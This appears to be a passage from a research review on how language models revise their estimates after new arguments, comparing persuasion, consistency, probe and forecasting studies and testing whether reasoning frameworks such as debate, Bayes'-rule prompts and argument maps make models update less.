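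The models agreed with the posters on only 54 to 59 percent of replies, where guessing would give 50. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half of the replies had persuaded the poster, kappa here equals discrimination, which is the share of persuasive replies a model accepts minus the share of unpersuasive replies it accepts. The table gives percentages and percentage points calculated from the study's error rates.

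| Model and role | Persuasive replies accepted | Unpersuasive replies accepted | Readiness to move | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 38% | 27% | 33 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as the poster | 57% | 44% | 50 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 84% | 75% | 80 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 20 | 6 |

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are about equally poor at predicting which replies persuaded people, although GLM-4.7 looks stubborn and Gemini looks gullible. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, its readiness to move fell from 80 to 20. All eight models became more resistant in that role. How stubborn a model appears can therefore depend heavily on the role the prompt gives it. The model isn't asked for its own opinion in either role, so these results may not apply to its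 own estimates.

A model's disagreement with the posters is not necessarily a fault. Replies that made only an emotional appeal persuaded 42 percent of posters, while the models accepted 24 percent of them on average. A model that discounts such replies may be judging better than the poster did, though there were only about 60 of them. People were also more likely to change their minds after assertively worded replies, which had no such effect on the models.

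The human labels are also imperfect. Each records one person's reaction, and another reader might have reacted differently to the same reply. The labels don't distinguish a small concession from a complete change of mind, and some of the "unpersuasive" replies may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. The comparison is useful for anyone who wants a model to simulate people, but it can't show how much a good reasoner should change their mind.

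### Consistency as a sign of competence

Even if nobody can tell whether an answer is right, its stability might indicate how competent the model is. Oesterheld tested this in the experiment described earlier, which used 398 rewordings of critiques from LMCA. He compared how much each model's ratings changed with the wording against how often the model ranked critiques differently from the experts, giving more weight to larger errors.

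Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking error was 0.38. That figure excludes one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.19. General ability could explain the link, since more capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

Comparing different prompts for the same model largely avoids that problem. Across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.24. If both measures are normally distributed, the more consistent of two prompts would also be the more accurate one about 58 percent of the time. In a similar but incomplete experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was only 0.03. The measurements were noisy, so the true correlations may be higher. Oesterheld leaves open whether more samples would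 make consistency a more reliable guide to accuracy.

A model can be consistent without being competent. GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the most consistent models in the experiment, but in the ranking by Cooper and colleagues it ordered critiques no better than chance.

These correlations also don't justify treating small updates as a sign of competence. A reworded critique contains nothing new, so the rating should stay the same. But a new critique may be a good reason to change an estimate, and this experiment can't detect when a model wrongly ignores one.

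Other consistency tests compare answers to different questions. Cooper and colleagues built one called ACCoRD for philosophical and other conceptual topics. For instance, one instance of a model estimates the probability of a claim, and another instance estimates the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The first estimate must be at least as high as the second. If it isn't, at least one of them must be wrong, whether or not the claims are true. But a model that answered 50 percent to both questions would pass.

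### Scoring by a model judge

Models often answer open questions in prose, and researchers use another model, the judge, to turn the prose into numbers. The judge's tendencies can then affect the result. In the study of moral dilemmas, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new considerations, scored the advice, and was also one of the models tested. On a sample of 50 answers per model, human raters gave exactly the same score as the judge 86 percent of the time and the same score as each other 94 percent of the time.

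The Gemini models were among the most responsive to the new considerations. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have responded more to the arguments because a model from their own family wrote them. Using a judge and an argument writer from different companies would help test this. Researchers can also ask the tested model for a probability directly, which avoids the need for a judge.

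A judge's scale can also be too coarse to show a change. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested how three small models responded to users who doubted the science of climate change, vaccines or evolution. A judge scoring the replies from 0 to 3 found almost no difference, because nearly all the scores were at one end of the scale. But when users doubted climate science, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as many phrases asserting the scientific consensus. When replies were compared in pairs, a judge rated the reply to the skeptical user as asserting the consensus more strongly in 64 percent of pairs.

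Llama showed no reaction on the 0-to-3 scale, but the count of phrases indicated that it had become more insistent. Neither measure shows whether its estimate changed, since someone can explain a point more forcefully to a skeptic without becoming more confident in it.

### Signals inside the model

A model may keep its answer because it considered a challenge and rejected it, or because it barely processed the challenge. Cheon looked for this difference in the models' internal activations. The study's questions have accepted scientific answers, but the method doesn't rely on those answers.

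For each model, Cheon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's activations whether the user had been neutral or strongly skeptical. The probe was right every time for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only 72 percent of the time for Mistral 7B, where guessing would give 50 percent. Mistral's replies about climate change hardly changed when the user was skeptical. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed robust only because it largely failed to represent the user's skepticism, while Qwen represented it and still did not change its position.

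The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The reported confidence intervals imply only about 50 examples per model. A probe can also miss information that the model uses, or detect information that the model does not use. Cheon tested for a causal effect by replacing some of Llama's activations after a skeptical prompt with activations from a neutral prompt. This restored the neutral behavior in half of the cases, but the result was not statistically significant.

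The distinction is also less clear in longer conversations. Cheon suggests that robustness like Qwen's should carry over to new situations better than Mistral's. But after five rounds of increasingly skeptical messages, Qwen's replies showed the largest drop in assertiveness of the three models, while Mistral's had become more assertive. The test used few questions, but the result gives little reason to trust a model's firmness just because the model registered the challenge.

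The coin-toss study described earlier offers another way to measure how firmly a model holds an estimate. Li and colleagues call this firmness the weight of a belief and calculate it as follows:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old evidence ÷ effect of the new evidence)

Each effect is how much the later estimate rises when the share of heads in that evidence rises. Suppose a model sees 16 new tosses. If raising the share of heads in the old evidence by 10 percentage points would raise the later estimate by 6 points, and the same increase in the new evidence would raise it by 2, the old evidence has three times the effect and counts as 16 × 3, or 48, tosses.

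Li and colleagues showed models the same 64 tosses either as a full sequence or as totals. The models gave the two forms different weight, even when both were matched to produce the same current estimate. In five of the six models run locally, the estimates then diverged after the same 16 new tosses. The gap almost disappeared when models reasoned first and wrote down the counts. In either form, the 64 tosses then carried as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should, although the models relied on the written counts even when those counts were wrong.

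The researchers also changed some models' estimates by altering their activations directly. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. These models' altered estimates were easier to change than estimates based on real evidence would have been.

A similar test could work on philosophical questions. In one session, a model would read ten good arguments about insect consciousness. In another, it would read only their conclusion, stated without support. The researcher would choose cases where both sessions ended with the same estimate, then add the same new critique to each. Nobody knows exactly how far either estimate should fall, but the one based on ten arguments should usually fall less.

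## Whether structured reasoning frameworks make answers change less

Using a reasoning framework, such as listing the arguments for and against a claim before answering, might make a model's answers steadier. The model may already have weighed most of the relevant considerations, so a later one should change its estimate less.

This reasoning applies to arguments much more than to facts. A model can think of street-cleaning lorries by itself, but it can't work out by reasoning that a festival is taking place around the corner. If a framework works by making the model more thorough, it should shrink updates after arguments and leave updates after unforeseeable facts about the same size in log odds. If both shrink equally, that would suggest the framework has only made the model less responsive to new considerations.

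### Comparing a framework with a plain prompt

To test whether a framework makes answers change less, a researcher asks a model the same questions with a plain prompt and with the framework, shows it the same new considerations after it answers, and compares how much its estimates change under the two prompts.

Suitable prompts already exist in forecasting research. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) has a plain prompt that asks for a number between 0 and 1 "with nothing else in your response," and another that asks for detailed reasoning first. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists a plain control prompt and several named frameworks, including "step-back" and "self-consistency." The step-back prompt asks the model to identify a general principle before it turns to the question. The self-consistency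 prompt asks it to write three answers using different lines of reasoning and choose the most consistent one.

A framework also makes the model write more than a plain prompt does, and the extra length alone could change the result. The test therefore needs a third condition in which the model reasons freely at about the same length. Many current models reason before answering even a plain prompt, so the researcher should also keep the model's reasoning setting the same in all three conditions.

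### A smaller update with two possible causes

Suppose the researcher tries two frameworks, F and G, and also asks each question in a fresh session with the consideration in the first prompt.

| Prompt | First estimate | Later estimate | Update | Estimate with the consideration from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 62% | 12 points | 62% |
| Framework F | 58% | 62% | 4 points | 62% |
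| Framework G | 50% | 54% | 4 points | 62% |

Both frameworks cut the update to a third of its size under the plain prompt, and the ratio is nearly the same in log odds. But the last column shows that they did so in different ways. With F, the model had already moved most of the way to 62 percent before it received the consideration, so its first estimate already reflected much of the point. With G, the first estimate reflected none of it, and the revised estimate still fell short of what the model would have given with the consideration from the start.

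Two further figures separate these cases. Call the distance from the first estimate to the estimate in the last column the gap.

share anticipated = 1 − (gap with the framework ÷ gap with the plain prompt)

share closed = update ÷ gap

The gap is 12 points with the plain prompt, 4 with F and 12 with G. The share anticipated is therefore 67 percent for F and 0 percent for G, and the share closed is 100 percent for F and 33 percent for G. When the plain prompt closes its whole gap, as it does here, the framework ratio (the update with the framework divided by the update with the plain prompt) equals (1 − share anticipated) × share closed, which is one third for both frameworks. Some gaps will be close to zero, so the researcher should calculate these shares from averages over many questions.

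Measuring the last column separately for each prompt matters because it helps show whether a small revision comes from anchoring on the first answer. If G produced 54 percent even with the consideration in the prompt from the start, anchoring would not be the explanation. The model might be undervaluing the consideration, or it might have already accounted for both the consideration and a good reply to it, in which case staying near 50 percent would be correct. To help distinguish these, the researcher can check whether the model's written reasoning included the consideration and a reply before the prompt introduced it. Testing weak considerations as well as strong ones would also help, since a model that undervalues everything will revise too little for both.

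### Other reasons for a smaller change

A framework can shift all of a model's first estimates without making the model take new considerations into account. *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* had two models forecast the collapse of 20 invented nations, using four theories of history as frameworks. Across 600 forecasts, a theory could move the whole set of estimates, but the nations stayed in almost the same order (correlation 0.98). Seven forecasts flipped, all toward collapse.

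Such a tilt can look like anticipation if the model uses the framework only for its first answer. Suppose the framework adds 8 points to every first estimate and the effect wears off by the second answer. A consideration that should raise the estimate to 62 percent then moves it up only 4 points from 58, exactly as F did. One that should lower it to 38 percent moves it down 20 points, compared with 12 under the plain prompt. The average update is still 12 points, so testing each question with considerations on both sides reveals the tilt.

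A framework that makes the model more confident will shrink its updates in percentage points, even if every argument has the same force. Measuring updates in log odds and comparing questions with similar first estimates avoids this problem.

After working through a framework, the model may also have several hundred words of its own reasoning in its context. Kumaran and colleagues found that showing a model only its first answer made it much less likely to switch, so a long defense of that answer could have a stronger effect. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared unsourced arguments with the same arguments labeled as the model's own, and a similar comparison could test this. A researcher could present the framework's reasoning both ways in fresh sessions, then add the new consideration. If the update is small only when the reasoning is labeled as the model's own, commitment is the cause. If the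 update is equally small without the label, the reasoning itself is having the effect.

The last confound is sampling noise, which can be large enough to produce the whole result. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that searches the web in up to ten steps. In one version, the agent keeps a "belief state," a running note of its probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On questions from prediction markets, keeping this note cut the standard deviation of forecasts across separate runs from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but raised it slightly with GPT-5.4.

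If the answers are independent and normally distributed, those figures imply a noise floor of 10.6 points without the note and 3.4 with it. A researcher who compared one run before a consideration with one run after it would therefore find that the note cut the average change by two thirds, even if the consideration had no effect. Part of the spread came from different runs finding different web pages, so the spread would be smaller in a test without searching.

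The researcher needs to measure the noise floor separately under each prompt and average several answers. With Murphy's spreads, if each estimate is a single answer, the difference between the updates with and without the note has a standard error of 14 points. Averaging 20 answers per estimate reduces the standard error to 3 points, which is enough to tell a 12-point update from a 4-point one on a typical question.

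### The closest direct test

Very few experiments appear to compare how much models revise their estimates with and without a named framework. Wilie and colleagues tried various prompting strategies on Belief-R, but that test measures only whether a model withdrew a conclusion.

The closest experiment comes from a forum post by Sebastian Krug, an independent researcher, titled *What happens when you try to change an LLM's mind*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each stated a position on a contested topic, such as free will or AI consciousness, and then read a counterargument. Krug used five topics and four prompts, which ranged from a neutral prompt to one with instructions meant to make the model less defensive. Running each combination of model, topic and prompt five times gave 300 trials.

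A judge model, Claude Sonnet, rated the replies on several scales, and Krug combined the ratings into three scores. The score for "belief inertia," where 1 means the position did not change, averaged 0.91 for Claude, 0.89 for Gemini and 0.81 for GPT-4o. Krug compared the four prompts on a different score, which measures how defensively the model reacted to a challenge to its identity.

| Model | Defensiveness with the neutral prompt | Defensiveness with the strongest instructions |
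|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Prompts can change how two of these models respond to a challenge, at least according to a judge model's scores. But the instructions were meant to reduce defensiveness rather than to make the model consider more arguments, and a defensiveness score does not measure how far an estimate moved. The result therefore provides very little evidence about the hypothesis.

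### How estimates change during the reasoning

Several studies show how reasoning frameworks affect a model's estimates before it sees any outside considerations. These studies are relevant to the hypothesis because a framework can help the model anticipate later arguments only if it makes the model weigh both sides.

He and colleagues compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with debate, in which a model argues against a copy of itself. Their Martingale Score is positive when estimates tend to move further toward the side they already favored. Averaging their scores over six models and three system prompts gives the following:

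| Subject | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions from a Reddit forum | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Decisions on scientific papers | 0.06 | 0.14 |

These averages keep the sign of each score. For step-by-step reasoning, He and colleagues report an average of 0.09 for papers, but this apparently counts three negative scores as positive.

In the study's regression, debate reduces entrenchment overall and has smaller individual updates. The table supports this for forecasts and opinions but not for papers, where debate had the higher score in 13 of 18 comparisons. The simple averages over all three subjects are almost equal, at 0.065 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.068 for debate. The comparison is also rough because the scores are per step, and a step is a turn in a debate but a paragraph in step-by-step reasoning.

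A small tendency can matter over a long chain of reasoning. With a score of 0.10 at every step, an estimate that starts 10 points above the average will, on average, be 16 points above it after five steps. The model's estimate is then more extreme when the later consideration is introduced, which alone makes its update look smaller in percentage points.

Telling a model to be open-minded did little. One system prompt told the model to "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong." The average score was 0.072 with this prompt and 0.075 with no system prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling the model to argue only for its existing view raised the average to 0.082, an increase that was reliable in the regression.

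All these changes came from the model's own reasoning, so they do not show how much the model would revise its final estimate if someone else argued against it.

#### Arguing against a correct answer

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) tests a three-stage framework called SIEV. The model answers a question (the thesis), a second copy of it writes a contradictory answer with reasons (the antithesis), and the first copy reconciles the two (the synthesis). Abbasloo ran 21 models on two old benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge, that most of the models had nearly mastered.

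| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% and 94% | 92% and 90% |
| GPT-5 | 97% and 82% | 92% and 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% and 79% | 90% and 77% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96% and 56% | 88% and 51% |

In this test, a procedure for weighing opposing arguments made answers change more, and mostly for the worse. All 21 models became less accurate on both benchmarks. GPT-5-chat's accuracy in mathematics fell by 40 points, so it must have changed at least 40 percent of its answers in that subject.

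How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the model. The antithesis contradicted the first answer on 85 percent of the mathematics questions for GPT-5-chat and on 96 percent for o3. If all the losses came from those questions, accuracy on them fell by 47 percentage points for GPT-5-chat and by 4 for o3.

The framework is also a poor fit for these questions. When the first answer to a sum is right, any contradictory answer is wrong, so telling the model to reconcile the two encourages it to give up a correct answer. On a philosophical question, moving partway toward a good objection could be reasonable. A fairer test of the hypothesis would have one model finish the synthesis and another only state a thesis, then show both an objection written by someone else and compare how much each revises its answer.

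#### A point that the model had but did not use

One of Murphy's examples shows that a model can keep careful notes of the evidence on both sides and still overlook what they imply. The question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run, the agent's estimate fell from 50 percent to 5 after its first search, then jumped to 65 when the agent found that the president had signed an order renaming the gulf. The estimate stayed at 65 for seven more steps. The agent then lowered it to 28 percent when submitting its forecast, although it had found nothing new since the previous step.

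Murphy attributes the drop to two clues already in the agent's material. The web address looked like one for an old, static page, and the site used map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear by the deadline, and the agent did not connect the clues in any of the other four runs. If a user had pointed out the problem with the maps a few steps earlier, the agent would probably have made a large and justified update, despite its notes. Murphy chose this single case because it was interesting, so it shows only that such lapses can happen.

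The notes were still useful on average. Murphy scores forecasts on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Keeping the notes raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no reliable effect for GPT-5.4. With the notes, the two Gemini models' forecasts were both steadier and more accurate.

### Frameworks based on Bayes' rule

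Bayes' rule specifies how far each piece of evidence should move an estimate. Murphy tested it as a reasoning framework by replaying the same search results for 80 questions and calculating the updates explicitly.

In separate calls, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The likelihood ratio was the first rating plus 0.5, divided by the second rating plus 0.5. Ratings of 8 and 5 give 8.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.5, which would move an estimate from 50 to 61 percent. Murphy then multiplied each change in log odds by a constant between 0 and 1, because successive searches often repeat the same evidence. With a constant of 0.35, the same ratings move the estimate only to 54 percent.

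| Method | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| First estimate, with no updating | 63.1 |
| Best version of Bayes' rule, full search results | 64.9 |
| Best version of Bayes' rule, summarized search results | 65.7 |
| Free-form updating by the agent | 70.4 |

The explicit versions did best when Murphy multiplied their calculated updates by a constant of 0.35 or less. For one version the best constant was zero, which means ignoring the evidence. Even then, the best version improved on the first estimate only about a third as much as the free-form agent did. Murphy chose the constants on the same 80 questions, which should have favored Bayes' rule.

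Shrinking the updates compensated for unreliable ratings and repeated evidence. It did not mean the model had already considered the information in the search results. Asking the model for the likelihood ratio in a single call worked even worse, because the weights were too large and often pointed in the wrong direction.

#### Telling a model to follow the rule

A simpler approach is to instruct the model to update as Bayes' rule requires. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this with evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Six models took the role of the court, read the evidence in three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. The evidence that favored the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other.

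One of the most basic properties of Bayes' rule is that the order of the evidence makes no difference once the court has heard all of it. Cheng and colleagues report that every model convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came first, and that this effect persisted when they told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

In the study's first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases when the prosecution's evidence came first and in 22 percent when the defense's did. The two courts had read different evidence at that stage, so the gap is not itself an order effect.

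The first-round figures are more useful for another comparison. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models rules that differ from Bayes' rule on purpose, including one that mixes the Bayesian answer with a fixed reference estimate:

later estimate = χ × reference estimate + (1 − χ) × Bayesian answer

With a reference estimate of 50 percent and χ at two thirds, a Bayesian answer of 62 percent becomes 54, the same answer framework G produced in the earlier example. Under this rule, the first-round gap between the two orders shrank from 65 to 24 points for GPT-5 and from 44 to 7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap grew from 16 to 32 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Like the small models in general, Llama 3.1 8B did not follow the rules reliably.

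Large models can become less responsive to evidence simply because the prompt tells them to, without considering anything they had missed before. Conviction rates measure this only roughly, since they depend on how sure the court must be to convict as well as on how far its estimate moved. Cheng and colleagues also tailored some of their tests to particular rules.

### Argument maps

Another type of framework has the model draw up a map of the arguments that support or attack a claim, then calculates the result from the strength of each argument. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out a common formula for this. The combined strength of several supporting arguments is

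support = 1 − (1 − first strength) × (1 − second strength) × …

and the combined strength of the attacking arguments, called attack, uses the same formula. When support is the larger of the two, the final estimate is

final estimate = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

where the base is the estimate before any arguments.

Suppose the base is 50 percent and every argument has a strength of 0.6. One supporting argument raises the estimate to 80 percent, a second to 92 and a third to 97. The steps shrink from 30 points to 12 and then 5, mostly because the estimate can't exceed 100 percent. In log odds, they shrink less, from 6.0 dB to 4.6 and then 4.2. Measuring in percentage points therefore exaggerates how much less each new argument matters when the map already contains others like it.

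By contrast, with this formula an opposing argument shifts the estimate more, measured in decibels, when the map already holds more arguments for the other side. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. An attack of strength 0.6 lowers the estimate from 50 to 20 percent (6.0 dB) on an empty map, from 92 to 62 percent (8.5 dB) after two supporting arguments, and by 11.8 dB after three. The arithmetic sets the size of these drops, not the model's judgment of how the arguments bear on each other.

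Han and colleagues tested whether such maps lead to better answers. On 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.4 percent of the time when it answered directly. The existing method ArgLLM, which has the model generate arguments on both sides and then applies the formula, was right 65.7 percent of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6 percent with two. In all six comparisons, ArgRAG, which builds a map from retrieved documents, did 3 to 16 percentage points worse than giving the model the documents directly.

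Han and colleagues' own method reached 78.4 percent accuracy. It generates a map of arguments from each debater's point of view and starts from a second model's direct estimate rather than from 50 percent. When they started from 50 percent, accuracy fell to 74.7 percent, so much of the gain came from using the direct estimate. The map helped most when that estimate was close to 50 percent. When the second model was at least 80 percent confident, the map corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

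These results concern accuracy, and no one added a further consideration after the map was complete. They still matter for the hypothesis because a framework that makes the first estimate worse leaves more for later considerations to correct. If a model started from such an estimate and barely revised it, the small revision would be a sign of G's fault rather than F's strength.

A map could still make the test easier to interpret, because it records which points the model had considered. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that divides an argument into six parts, including the claim, the evidence, the assumption that connects the two, and any rebuttals. The language model can propose changes to the map, but a person has to accept them. If a later consideration already appears in the map as a rebuttal, a small update is easier to justify. Vink and colleagues evaluated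 the tool with four professionals and three worked scenarios to see how well it fits the way people build and revise arguments.

### Setting the size of the update by rule

A system can also take the decision about how far to move away from the language model. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, did this for simulated debaters. A language model extracts the arguments from each message, and either that model or a separate classifier rates their strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then updates the debater's position:

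change in log odds = ± ln(1 + strength × u)

Each argument's sign depends on which side it supports. Uptake, u, sets how much later arguments count, and a second setting controls how much the debater's starting arguments count. The language model then writes a reply that fits the calculated position.

An argument of strength 0.63 moves the position from 50 percent to 62 percent when the uptake u is 1, and to 54 percent when u is 0.28. Low uptake therefore produces framework G's behavior regardless of the argument's content.

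The engine also has a mechanism that resembles framework F. When a new argument closely matches a stored one on the same side, the engine counts only the stronger of the two. Repeating an argument therefore has no effect, and a better version of an old argument adds only the difference in strength. This keeps track of what the debater has already heard, but it relies on textual similarity, so it could treat a new point as an old one.

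Small updates in this system are not evidence that reasoning makes models steadier, because the researcher chooses the settings. Yang and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with 2,495 records of participants who gave their opinions before and after a discussion. It predicted final opinions best for people who had moved in the direction of the arguments they received. Across all participants the gains were modest, because many did not change their minds or changed them for reasons the extracted arguments did not capture.

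A researcher could use the engine to check a test of the hypothesis before applying it to real frameworks. They could set the uptake so that every update is a third of its normal size, have the model express the resulting positions in words, and see whether the measurements recover the ratio of one third. Yang and colleagues found that a judge model's scores for such texts correlated at 0.96 with the positions the engine had assigned, so a failure to recover the ratio would probably be due to a fault in the test.
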